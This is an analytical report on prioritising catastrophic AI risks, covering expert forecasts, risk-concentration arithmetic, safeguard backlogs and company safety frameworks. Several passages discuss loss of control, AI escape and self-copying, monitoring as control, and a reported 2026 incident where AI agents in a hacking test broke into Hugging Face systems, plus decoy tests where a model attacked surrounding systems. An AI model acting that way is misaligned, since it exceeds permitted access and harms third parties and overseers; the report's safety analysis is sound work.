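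AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) looked for cases of foresight in which people made specific efforts to address a severe problem decades ahead, without widespread concern among scientists or experience of anything similar. The researchers checked 20 leads and found no clear example, though six might qualify on closer study, including early work on antibiotic resistance and quantum-safe cryptography. The search took only 10 to 20 hours, so it could easily have missed some cases. Still, if such foresight were common, even a quick search should have found a clear example.

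The European Environment Agency distinguishes ignorance in the institution that has to decide from ignorance in society as a whole. Better lists of hazards can fix the first kind by putting an inspector's report or an obscure paper in front of the right official. They would not have helped with leaded petrol, because the Surgeon General had the warning before the fuel went on sale. That case lacked independent research and an advance agreement on how much evidence would be enough to stop. American law set a similar standard for ozone in 1977, allowing action without conclusive proof if there was a "reasonable expectation" of harm. The ban on CFCs in spray cans followed, eight years before anyone reported the ozone hole. AI companies' if-then commitments are also an attempt to settle in advance how much evidence is enough to act, and their value depends on whether companies keep them when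 doing so is against their interests.

This record does not automatically favour general resilience either. A government that ignores a professor's warning about lead may also neglect its hospitals. Resilience has one political advantage, since work on it can begin without first winning an argument with a particular industry. But slow, cumulative and permanent harms mostly have to be stopped at the source. Spare beds and backup generators would not have restored the abilities children lost to lead, or closed the ozone hole over Antarctica.

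A general precaution might have worked against CFCs even though nobody could name the harm. The European Environment Agency notes that CFCs were new to nature, spread everywhere and took a very long time to break down, and that enough was known about this persistence from the start to serve as a warning. A regulator could have required extra caution for anything with those properties, knowing only that a mistake would be impossible to undo. The closest equivalent in AI is publishing a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, because the developer cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded.

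## Whether a few domains carry most of the catastrophic risk

Anyone with a limited budget needs to know how concentrated the risk is, meaning the share of total expected harm that comes from the few largest hazards. The histories of asbestos and leaded petrol give an idea of how often people miss a hazard, but not of how much of the total danger comes from the hazards they miss. Counting hazards doesn't measure concentration either, because they differ so much in severity. The 1,725 entries in the AI Risk Repository, for example, include both engineered pandemics and students using chatbots to write their essays.

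### How quickly the harm tapers off

Suppose there are 100 hazards, ranked from most to least harmful. In a gentle decline, the second does half as much harm as the first, the third a third as much, and the hundredth a hundredth. The top ten then account for about 56 per cent of all harm:

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100) = 2.93 ÷ 5.19 ≈ 0.56

In a steep decline, harm falls with the square of the rank, so the second hazard does a quarter as much harm as the first and the third a ninth. The top ten now account for about 95 per cent:

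(1 + 1/2² + … + 1/10²) ÷ (1 + 1/2² + … + 1/100²) = 1.550 ÷ 1.635 ≈ 0.95

Adding another 900 hazards to the bottom of each ranking reduces the first share to 39 per cent but leaves the second at 94 per cent. A longer list therefore matters much more if harm declines gently down the ranking than if it declines steeply. Nobody has measured which pattern better fits AI.

The case for general resilience depends heavily on this difference. If a threat list names exactly the top ten, resilience is the better investment in the gentle case as long as it works more than 56 per cent as well as the specific safeguards. In the steep case it would have to work more than 95 per cent as well, which is hardly plausible.

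But a steep decline also makes an error in the list matter much more. If the people who write the list overlook the largest hazard and name the second to eleventh largest, their list covers only 34 per cent of the harm in the steep case, instead of 95. Concentrated risk is a good reason for a short list only if people can tell which hazards are largest.

### Why biology, cyberattacks and loss of control

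Most harm stays limited because its source runs out or someone can correct it. A bomb explodes once, a swindler has only so many hours in the day, and a manufacturer can recall a faulty heater. The case for concentrating on biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control is that these hazards can escape such limits. Four properties make this possible: the harm copies itself, it can reach the whole world, an intelligent adversary directs it, or it resists correction once it has started.

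An engineered disease could have all four properties. If each patient infects two others, a single case leads to more than a million new cases in the twentieth round of infection. Air travel carries the disease between continents, an attacker can choose where to release it and perhaps which drugs it resists, and nobody can recall it. The attacker can't control its spread either, which probably deters most governments and anyone who wants to survive the attack. Threat lists usually group chemical weapons with biological ones, but chemical weapons lack the first property because a nerve agent does not replicate.

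*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median specialist saw a 0.3 per cent chance each year of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. That would raise the five-year chance from about 1.5 per cent to about 7 per cent. According to *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, the specialists brought their estimates back close to the original level when they assumed mandatory screening of DNA orders and safeguards on the models, so they thought targeted measures would work at least in this domain.

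Malicious software can spread faster than any disease, and computers all over the world run the same vulnerable programs. Attackers can also watch the defenders and change tactics. But engineers can disconnect, wipe and repair machines, and computer failures seldom kill people directly. The NotPetya worm of 2017 did an estimated $10 billion of damage worldwide, but no deaths were clearly traced to it. To kill millions, a cyberattack would probably have to cut off power or water in many places for weeks. A cyberattack is therefore a strong candidate for the costliest AI disaster of the next few years, but is less likely to be the deadliest.

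*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". A capable system could then copy itself across networks, reach most of the world and act as an adversary in its own right. It would also resist correction by definition, since a system that people could easily switch off would not count. These four properties show how bad loss of control would be, but not how likely it is. The *Singapore Consensus* reports no consensus on the likelihood and judges the AI systems of June 2025 incapable of it. The models that broke into real computers during tests a year later were more capable, but they were pursuing their assigned tasks and not trying to escape.

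The three domains also differ in how advanced AI must be to cause a catastrophe. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that narrow expertise in biology or hacking is enough for a disaster, whereas loss of control requires AI that can do almost everything a human can. If so, AI could cause a biological or cyber catastrophe years before loss of control, and a government that waited for signs of general intelligence would prepare too late for either.

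### War, concentrated power and slow loss of influence

War can do enormous harm even though weapons don't copy themselves, because states keep supplying them. Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, estimated the chance that each of various causes would kill more than a million people in at least one of the next ten years. War was the highest at 23 per cent. AI was at 10 per cent, with individual forecasts from 1 to 40, and biological weapons were at only 2.2 per cent.

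AI might account for some of the risk of war, though much of that risk has nothing to do with AI. One of the forecasters saw a 40 per cent chance of AI far beyond human ability within ten years. The forecaster put the chance of a war this deadly at about 60 per cent if such AI arrives, because it would destabilise relations between states, and at about 25 per cent if it doesn't. Those guesses imply a total chance of 39 per cent, of which 14 points come from AI. If they are roughly right, war belongs on a list of catastrophic AI risks, although companies generally leave it off their threat lists.

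Concentration of power spreads less easily than a disease, but it is very hard to correct, because a ruler who controls the courts, the press and vote counting also controls the usual means of removal. Until now, such a ruler has needed thousands of soldiers, police officers and officials, any of whom might refuse an order. AI systems that do their work could remove the risk of refusal.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts in May and June 2026 for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The experts considered a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030. The median expert gave a roughly 25 per cent chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040, and a 5 per cent chance that three would. Democracies have recovered from authoritarian rule before,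 so not all of these cases would be permanent. Still, a 25 per cent chance of losing two large democracies is a serious risk, and neither DNA screening nor better-secured software would do much to reduce it.

People could also lose influence without anyone seizing it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) summarises this idea, which Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues call gradual disempowerment. Economies, governments and cultures have mostly had to respond to ordinary people because they needed people's work, judgement and consent. If AI can replace all three, strikes, consumer choice and voting may lose their force. For example, a government that collects most of its taxes from a few automated companies could withstand a general strike with little difficulty. Each step might look like a sensible saving, so there may be no point at which anyone declares an emergency.

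Gradual disempowerment could be a fourth domain or part of the third, loss of control, depending on how loss of control is defined. The Singapore definition includes "passively ceding control", which could cover gradual disempowerment. Company tests for loss of control, however, mostly check whether a model can sabotage or escape, and a model could pass them all and still make its users' opinions irrelevant. Safeguards may therefore cover only part of a domain that appears on a threat list.

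### What 272 experts thought

The most detailed comparison of AI risks is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three. It used the 24 subdomains of the AI Risk Repository as its list of risks.

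For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this twice, once assuming organisations carry on as usual and once assuming "pragmatic" mitigation, meaning cost-effective efforts by companies and governments. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy.

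If organisations carried on as usual, 18 of the 24 risks would each have at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The table lists the five risks with the highest average severity. It also includes AI systems that pursue their own goals, the category closest to loss of control.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
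| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, weapons design and self-copying, whether the harm comes from misuse or an accident. Mitigation reduced every risk, but environmental harm was still at 12 per cent afterwards, inequality and unemployment was at 11 per cent, and none of the 24 risks fell below 5 per cent.

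These figures do not look like a steep decline. The three categories that best match the rival argument (dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and AI pursuing its own goals) make up less than a quarter of the summed chances for all 24 risks. If all the risks were equally likely, the three would make up an eighth, so the experts did consider them worse than average, but not overwhelmingly so. The order at the top is also uncertain. The five worst risks all scored between 3.44 and 3.49 on the five-point severity scale, and the 95 per cent interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15.1 to 27.5 per cent.

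The experts' personal worries were spread out too. Each expert could choose up to three of the 24 risks as their main concerns for the next five years. Only 26.8 per cent chose the most common concern, weapons and cyberattacks. Centralisation of power followed with 23.5 per cent, disinformation and influence with 22.1, and dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality with 21.6 each. If everyone had chosen three at random, each risk would have received 12.5 per cent.

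### Why the Delphi figures may understate concentration

The study is good evidence that AI experts worry about many different things, but much weaker evidence about how total harm divides among them. The categories overlap, so a single bad event could add to half a dozen of the percentages. For example, if an AI system helps somebody build a biological weapon, the disaster could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Competition is mostly a cause of other risks, so its score may partly repeat theirs.

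The percentages also cannot show the chance of at least one catastrophe, which depends on how the risks overlap. If 18 risks each had a 10 per cent chance and were independent, that chance would be 85 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁸). If every catastrophe belonged to all the categories at once, it would be no higher than 21.5 per cent, the chance of the most likely risk. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined chance, and they warn that the outcomes are probably correlated.

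The experts also rated severity only for risks in their own fields, in groups that ranged from 34 people for environmental harm to 163 for the lack of transparency in AI systems. This is reasonable, since a specialist in labour markets may know little about pathogens, but people often choose a field because they think its dangers are serious. If each group rates its own subject highly, the 24 scores will be more alike than they should be. The question about main concerns avoids this problem because everyone saw all 24 risks. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on that question but twentieth for severity, so the choice of question affects the ranking.

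The biggest difficulty is probably the low threshold for catastrophe. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's own summary, points out that most risk management frameworks would call a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe in five years intolerable, and 18 risks reach that level. But the study counts a loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, which is roughly a thousandth of what the world produces in a year. It equates that loss with a million deaths, or $100,000 per life, while governments in rich countries commonly value the prevention of one death at several million dollars. The instructions published by MIT FutureTech also told experts to use the highest level that any type of harm might reach, so a risk could count as catastrophic for its economic cost even if nobody died.

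Losses from ordinary crime can easily reach that scale. Victims reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. The median expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected $25 billion in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028, even if AI progress is slow. On those forecasts, the total would pass $100 billion before 2030 unless losses dip in between. Only part of that would be due to AI, and the Delphi experts may not have added up losses in this way. But if some did, they were counting many separate thefts as a catastrophe, which is a very different problem from a pandemic. Saeri and colleagues originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it when people who tested the survey pointed out that some damage already exceeded that.

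### How the ranking changes with the threshold

The risk most likely to kill a million people may be far less likely than another to kill a billion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cyberattack has a 20 per cent chance of killing more than a million people, and that this chance falls by a factor of ten for each tenfold increase in deaths. Suppose also that an engineered disease has only a 5 per cent chance of killing that many, but that its chance falls only by a factor of three, because an outbreak that has already killed millions is hard to stop.

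| Deaths | Cyberattack | Engineered disease |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 million | 20% | 5% |
| More than 10 million | 2% | 1.7% |
| More than 100 million | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| More than 1 billion | 0.02% | 0.2% |

The cyberattack is four times as likely to pass the lowest threshold, but the disease is about nine times as likely to pass the highest. The disease also has the higher expected toll, at about 2.4 million deaths compared with about 740,000 for the cyberattack, even if each disaster kills only the minimum for its row. A survey covering only the lowest threshold would therefore rank the cyberattack above the disease, which is the wrong order for saving the most lives. If the other hazards resemble the cyberattack, it would also make the risk look more evenly spread than it is.

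Real forecasts show a similar reversal. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people, including "superforecasters" with a record of accurate short-term predictions, estimated the chance of global disasters. A catastrophe was defined as an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, within five years. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the median superforecaster saw a 4 per cent chance of such a catastrophe from nuclear weapons by 2100 and a 2.13 per cent chance of one from AI. But superforecasters rated AI roughly ten times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause human extinction. They apparently thought that most people would survive even a terrible nuclear war, but that an AI disaster of that size might well kill everyone.

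Forecasters disagree about these risks. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median specialist gave a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6 per cent chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9 and 1 per cent. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the gap was especially wide on AI and that neither group changed its forecasts much after four months of discussion. The superforecasters have succeeded mostly on short-term political and economic questions, so it is uncertain whether their forecasts for 2100 deserve more trust than the specialists'.

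The institute's 2026 survey used two thresholds. The lower was an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62 per cent chance by 2050, and the median superforecaster 70 per cent. They most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Transport accidents and deliberate human use of AI as a weapon ranked lower. The higher threshold was again the death of more than a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave an AI-related catastrophe of that size by 2050 a 1 per cent chance if AI progress is slow and a 5 per cent chance if it is rapid.

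| Forecast | Threshold | Period | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 50 deaths or $100 billion, caused by AI | By 2050 | 62% |
| *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, specialists | 100,000 deaths in a human-caused epidemic | Each year | 0.3%, or 1.5% with more capable models |
| Saeri and colleagues, experts | 1 million deaths, $100 billion or similar harm | 2025–2030 | 21.5% for dangerous capabilities |
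| Samotsvety, forecasters | 1 million deaths in one year, caused by AI | Ten years from 2024 | 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | A tenth of humanity, caused by AI | By 2030 | 0.08% with slow progress, 1% with rapid |
| Hadshar, superforecasters | A tenth of humanity, caused by AI | By 2100 | 2.13% |
| Hadshar, superforecasters | Human extinction, caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.38% |

The rows differ in who answered, when they answered and how far ahead they were looking, so we cannot use the table to work out precisely how fast risk falls as the threshold rises. The averages also differ, because Saeri and colleagues report means, which a few very worried people can raise, while the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians. If nine people say 1 per cent and a tenth says 90, the mean is about 10 per cent and the median is 1. Even so, a threshold 800 times as high must explain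 much of the drop from 21.5 per cent in the Delphi study to 1 per cent or less in the 2026 survey.

Counting deaths also misses some catastrophes. A permanent dictatorship, or a world in which people no longer influence their governments, might kill few people and do no great economic damage. It would then fall below every threshold in the table except the Delphi study's, which also covers the global collapse of democracy. According to the study, permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to the one million deaths listed alongside it. With the higher figure, centralisation of power might have ranked as the worst risk by a wide margin.

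None of these forecasts splits the risk of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity among biology, cyberattacks and loss of control. The claim that those three carry most of the risk at that scale therefore rests mainly on their four properties. The argument is persuasive for engineered diseases and loss of control, but much less so for cyberattacks, which seem more likely to do the most damage in smaller catastrophes. War also belongs on the list, as does concentrated power if lasting oppression counts as a catastrophe. Five domains still make a short list, but they aren't the ones most companies concentrate on.

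### Room for the unexpected

Samotsvety's forecasters gave "the unexpected", meaning events missing from their list, a 21 per cent chance of killing more than a million people in at least one of the next ten years. Most surveys leave this category out. The estimate was almost as high as the one for war and twice the one for AI. One forecaster found it funny that the estimate was so high "despite having really tried to catalog everything that could plausibly go wrong".

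If the third world war counts as part of war, the unexpected makes up about a quarter of the summed probabilities on the list. This falls between the tenth and the third that the history of technology suggested for unforeseen harms.

That quarter probably overstates the share of risk from hazards nobody has described. Only four forecasters estimated the unexpected risks, and the entry seems to include familiar dangers, such as famine, that the group had not forecast separately. The list also covers all causes of mass death, so the share for AI could be quite different. But if a survey gives experts 24 named risks and no space for anything else, its results will always attribute all the danger to those risks. Adding a line for "something not on this list" to the next Delphi study would take almost no effort, and it would give the first direct estimate of how much AI risk experts think the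 lists are missing.

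## Whether safeguards made one hazard at a time can keep pace

Even a complete list of hazards protects no one until people build safeguards against them. Premise 3 of the open-ended argument is that people cannot build these safeguards as fast as new hazards appear. Whether that is true depends mainly on how often hazards appear that need their own safeguards, and on how long each safeguard takes to build.

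### Biological misuse, from warning to safeguard

A safeguard begins when somebody notices a hazard and describes it clearly enough for others to work on. People then devise a test for it, choose a threshold at which protection becomes necessary, build the protection, check that it works and maintain it. Safeguards against the use of chatbots to help make biological weapons have gone through all these stages, and most of the dates are public.

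In June 2023, Emily Soice, Kevin Esvelt and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described a classroom exercise in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* Students without scientific training had an hour to find out whether chatbots could help them start a pandemic. The chatbots suggested four possible pathogens and named DNA suppliers that were unlikely to screen orders.

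Three months later, on 19 September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its policy, which included a threshold for this kind of help. Developing good tests took longer. Jackson and colleagues explain that a test score can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but not how likely anyone is to use it or how much harm would follow. Anthropic at first fixed its tests in advance, but stopped doing so in October 2024 because such tests might miss emerging risks and the most accurate ones changed too often for the board to approve beforehand. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six because it found that the shorter cycle left its teams too little time to improve their methods.

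The protections took effect in May 2025, 23 months after the MIT paper and 20 months after the first policy. Shortly before, Anthropic had narrowed the accompanying security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders who might steal the model. It reasoned that a biological catastrophe was more likely to come from many people using a trick to get past the filters than from a theft by one of a few employees. That reasoning is plausible, but the change also made the standard easier to meet.

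Anthropic switched the safeguard on as a precaution, for the first model it could not confidently place below the threshold, so the 20 months do not show that the safeguard was late. OpenAI took a similar step at about the same time. In June 2025, as its models approached its own threshold for biology, it set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and tighter security.

Checking safeguards has taken longer still. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that could match the combined efforts of the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for finding ways around its filters. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), between April and September the company compared an automated system with the outsiders' work on its biological-weapons filters, and it met the goal on 6 October.

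Safeguards need maintenance indefinitely, because attackers keep trying new tricks and the hazard itself changes as models improve. Anthropic now has a second threshold, rewritten in May 2026, for models that could replace the rare specialists needed to develop new weapons with effects comparable to Covid-19 or worse. It plans to extend the existing protections to more kinds of request, so the second safeguard should take fewer resources than the first.

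Biological weapons are probably a favourable case. The danger is easy to explain, the companies are rich, and governments were interested from the start. A less well-known hazard might take much longer or never get past the second stage.

### When a backlog grows

A simple model shows how the pace of the work matters:

yearly growth of the backlog = new hazards per year − (number of teams ÷ years per safeguard)

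Suppose six new hazards appear each year, and five teams each take 18 months to build a safeguard against one. Together they finish about 3.3 safeguards a year, so the backlog grows by about 2.7 a year and reaches about 27 after a decade. If each safeguard takes nine months instead, the same teams can finish about 6.7 a year and no backlog builds up. Nine teams working at the original speed would finish six a year, just enough to keep up.

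Even if safeguards are completed as fast as new hazards appear, some hazards will be unguarded at any given time. If six new hazards appear each year and each goes unguarded for nine months, an average of 4.5 are unguarded at any moment (6 × 0.75).

Finished safeguards also need upkeep, which slows work on new ones. If each takes up a tenth of a team's time, five occupy half a team. The remaining four and a half teams can complete exactly six new safeguards a year at the faster speed, just enough to keep up, so the backlog starts growing again once there is a sixth to maintain. With fifty to maintain, all five teams would be doing nothing but upkeep. Retiring old safeguards or automating their upkeep may therefore matter as much as building new ones quickly.

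All the numbers in this example are invented, and there are no good figures to replace them. New forms of AI hazard have recently appeared every few months, but nobody has counted how many of them need a new safeguard. The example's 18 months is close to Anthropic's 20 months for biology, but that is a single case. Nobody outside the companies knows the cost of upkeep, and the companies may not know it either.

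Even the number of teams is uncertain. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its catastrophic-risk team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. If outsiders can't agree on whether one of the best-known teams in the field still exists, they are unlikely to estimate the field's total capacity well. The experts at the workshop run by Jackson and colleagues thought this capacity was too small. They worried that risk modelling and the testing of AI systems lacked resources and would struggle to keep up with new risks.

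The model also gives every hazard equal weight. Sensible teams would start with the worst, so a backlog of 27 could consist of minor scams. The share of risk that the finished safeguards cover therefore matters more than the number of hazards left. But teams can rank hazards only after somebody has described them and at least roughly estimated their severity.

### How threat lists change

A company or government usually has to put a hazard on its threat list before anyone will pay for a safeguard. The main lists differ in how they name hazards and how easily people can add new ones.

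| Threat list | Named dangers | How new ones get added |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | Companies must look for other large-scale risks |
| California's SB 53 | Help with weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks and serious crimes by unsupervised models; models evading control | The legislature amends the law |
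| New York's RAISE Act | Severe harms, such as automated crime and AI-assisted biological weapons | The legislature amends the law |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | The company revises its policy, eight times in 34 months so far |
| Google, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment | The company reviews the list at least once a year |
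| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical capabilities; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | The company applies five selection criteria |

The two American laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, set a minimum size of harm. As Jackson and colleagues summarise it, SB 53 concerns risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must also come from a single incident, which excludes gradual harms such as a slow loss of public influence over government. The RAISE Act requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents.

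The EU Code, the most open of the lists, calls for "state of the art" methods for modelling risks. Jackson and colleagues point out that it does not define these methods, and experts have not agreed on what they are. A company could therefore search halfheartedly for dangers the Code does not name and still claim to comply. In May 2026, OpenAI responded to the Californian and European rules with a separate governance framework (OpenAI, 2026), while keeping its older *Preparedness Framework* as the basis for managing the most serious risks.

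The companies' records show how long changes take. Anthropic took 13 months to make its first revision. In October 2024 it added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It also reduced another threshold, for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own, to a checkpoint, because it had decided that the abilities it first described did not call for stronger safeguards. Removing an unnecessary trigger for safeguards frees people for other work. The threshold for AI research has been harder to settle. Anthropic split it in two in March 2025 and reworked it in April and July 2026, saying that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". None of the four current thresholds is specifically about cyberattacks, which the company has addressed through Project Glasswing instead.

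Google's first list of domains, from May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, a summary in AGORA, a database of AI governance documents. Google added harmful manipulation 16 months later, in September 2025, as Axios reported in *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Google's entry for manipulation was still marked "exploratory" in April 2026. Laura Weidinger and colleagues at the same company had included manipulation in their taxonomy of risks more than three years before Google added it to the list.

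Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) derives its thresholds from "the main foreseeable paths" to severe harm, so it leaves unforeseen hazards to the company's wider research. It also relies on society to cope with some of the hazards it names. For manipulation, Google recommends only moderate protection against theft of the model, partly because the harm would be slower and social defences could work. It gives a similar reason for its recommendation on cyberattacks. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the new version, considers it an improvement but criticises its dependence on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

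OpenAI, by contrast, included persuasion in its trial framework of December 2023 but dropped it as a tracked category 16 months later in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), leaving it to other policies. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that a danger must meet all five of the company's criteria to be tracked. Gradual changes in what people believe would rarely count as immediate or irreversible, as the criteria require. Fortune (2025) found safety experts divided over the revision, with some praising its clearer categories and its attention to newer threats, such as models that evade safeguards.

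Within five months, one leading company removed manipulation from its list of hazards, the EU put it on a list of four, and another leading company added it. No discovery about manipulation explains all three decisions. They seem to reflect different views about which harms such lists should cover, and a faster process for revising the lists would not resolve that disagreement.

### Britain's plan for influenza

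The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Officials had long studied and planned for influenza, but their preparations were inadequate for Covid-19. The inquiry's first module covered June 2009 to January 2020 and drew on more than 200 witness statements, according to NHS Providers' *UK Covid-19 public inquiry* (2024).

Few people in government had seen the problem. The BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic* recounts that an official review praised Britain's "world-leading capabilities" a year before the pandemic. By the end of 2023, more than 235,000 people in Britain had died with Covid. The inquiry thought better planning might have avoided some of the human and financial losses, as Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* also reports.

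The British government included a new infectious disease in its public National Risk Register of 2017, but estimated that an outbreak would cause at most about 100 deaths, compared with up to 750,000 for pandemic influenza. Spending the money on influenza was reasonable given those estimates, but the government was wrong to assume that an outbreak of a new disease would stay small. As a result, Britain entered 2020 with a stockpile of influenza drugs that did nothing against a coronavirus, and no system for large-scale testing and contact tracing.

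Officials had chances to correct the entry. The inquiry found a failure to learn from emergency exercises and from other outbreaks, according to Pulse Today, a magazine for family doctors. One exercise in 2016 simulated an outbreak of MERS, which is caused by a coronavirus. The inquiry also described the institutions responsible for emergency planning as "labyrinthine", which may help to explain why a lesson learned in one office did not change the plans in another.

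This is good evidence that planners can list a hazard for years while misjudging its size. It is weaker evidence for general resilience, because Britain had little of that either. The inquiry found that health and social care were running close to or beyond capacity in normal times, and that high rates of heart disease, diabetes and obesity had made the population more vulnerable. Because Britain had both a narrow plan and little spare capacity, its experience cannot show which would have been better to fix.

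### One safeguard for many hazards

A plan for respiratory viruses in general would have helped Britain against both influenza and Covid. Similarly, one safeguard against AI misuse can cover a whole domain. A filter that blocks detailed help with dangerous pathogens does not need a new version for each pathogen.

If existing safeguards already deal with 45 per cent of new hazards, only 3.3 of the six each year need new work, and the five teams can keep up even at 18 months per safeguard. The slow growth in the number of broad risk categories suggests that such overlap is common. But planners have to define the domain of each safeguard broadly enough in advance. British planners, for example, prepared for influenza and wrongly believed that this covered pandemics in general.

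Safeguards inside a model can cover even more hazards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes three that the company applies during both research and public use. Alignment training makes a model less likely to take harmful actions, monitoring detects them if they happen, and security measures limit what the model can reach. All three apply whether the model is writing software or ordering laboratory supplies.

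OpenAI expanded all three after an incident in the summer of 2026, when AI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test with decoy targets to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its assigned task. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its older model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests when its usual safeguards were off. The newer Astra never did. The improvement is impressive, but the decoys resemble the incident that inspired them, so the test provides less evidence about kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen.

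These broad safeguards require a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much as the activity it covers, and warns users that false alarms will sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Because the safeguards are broad, a trick that gets past the filters for one subject may also work for others. A company's safeguards also don't cover models that other people run. And a monitor that looks for break-ins and data theft wouldn't detect a chatbot encouraging a lonely user's delusions.

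The Hugging Face incident also showed that a developer can have a suitable safeguard and fail to apply it everywhere it is needed, a problem the backlog model leaves out. OpenAI's later tests suggested that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. But its monitoring concentrated on the research it considered most dangerous and did not cover every run in which a model could use tools.

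### Longer lists and faster work

Companies can add hazards to an incomplete threat list, but a new entry is only an early stage in developing a safeguard. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found a process for updates in the policies of 12 companies. Anthropic has recently been revising its policy every month or two, though most of those revisions changed definitions and procedures. Google's policy lists manipulation as a hazard, but researchers are still working out how to measure it.

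AI could shorten the later stages. Anthropic took less than eight months to build and check the automated system that tests its biological filters, and finished almost three months before its deadline. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon. In the example, halving the time per safeguard is enough to remove the backlog, so even moderate help from AI might let safeguards keep pace.

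The same help would also make hazards arrive faster. Anthropic warns in its policy that automated AI research could make all the threats on its list "(and more) develop very quickly". Its threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, with automation plausibly a large part of the cause. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 the company announced it had met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models rather than what it has observed in current ones. If hazards arrived twice as fast and teams also worked twice as fast, the backlog in the example would grow by 5.3 a year instead of 2.7. To keep pace, safeguards would have to speed up more than hazards do, and it is far from certain that they will.

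In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as having reached its "High" threshold for cybersecurity. By 7 August, it had concluded that Astra might have reached the next threshold, "Critical", which roughly means that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI had six months between the two, less than a third of the time Anthropic took to go from its first policy to working protections against biological hazards.

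Even so, OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with protections that its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger. The company could build on cyber safeguards it had been improving with every release since February. On a set of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Further filters were in place to catch some of the attempts that Astra did not refuse.

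OpenAI also gave itself more time by pausing some of its training for two weeks, keeping its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August and delaying parts of Astra's release. In the model's terms, it slowed the arrival of hazards as well as finishing safeguards faster. A company can delay only its own models, and only for as long as it is willing to accept the drawbacks.

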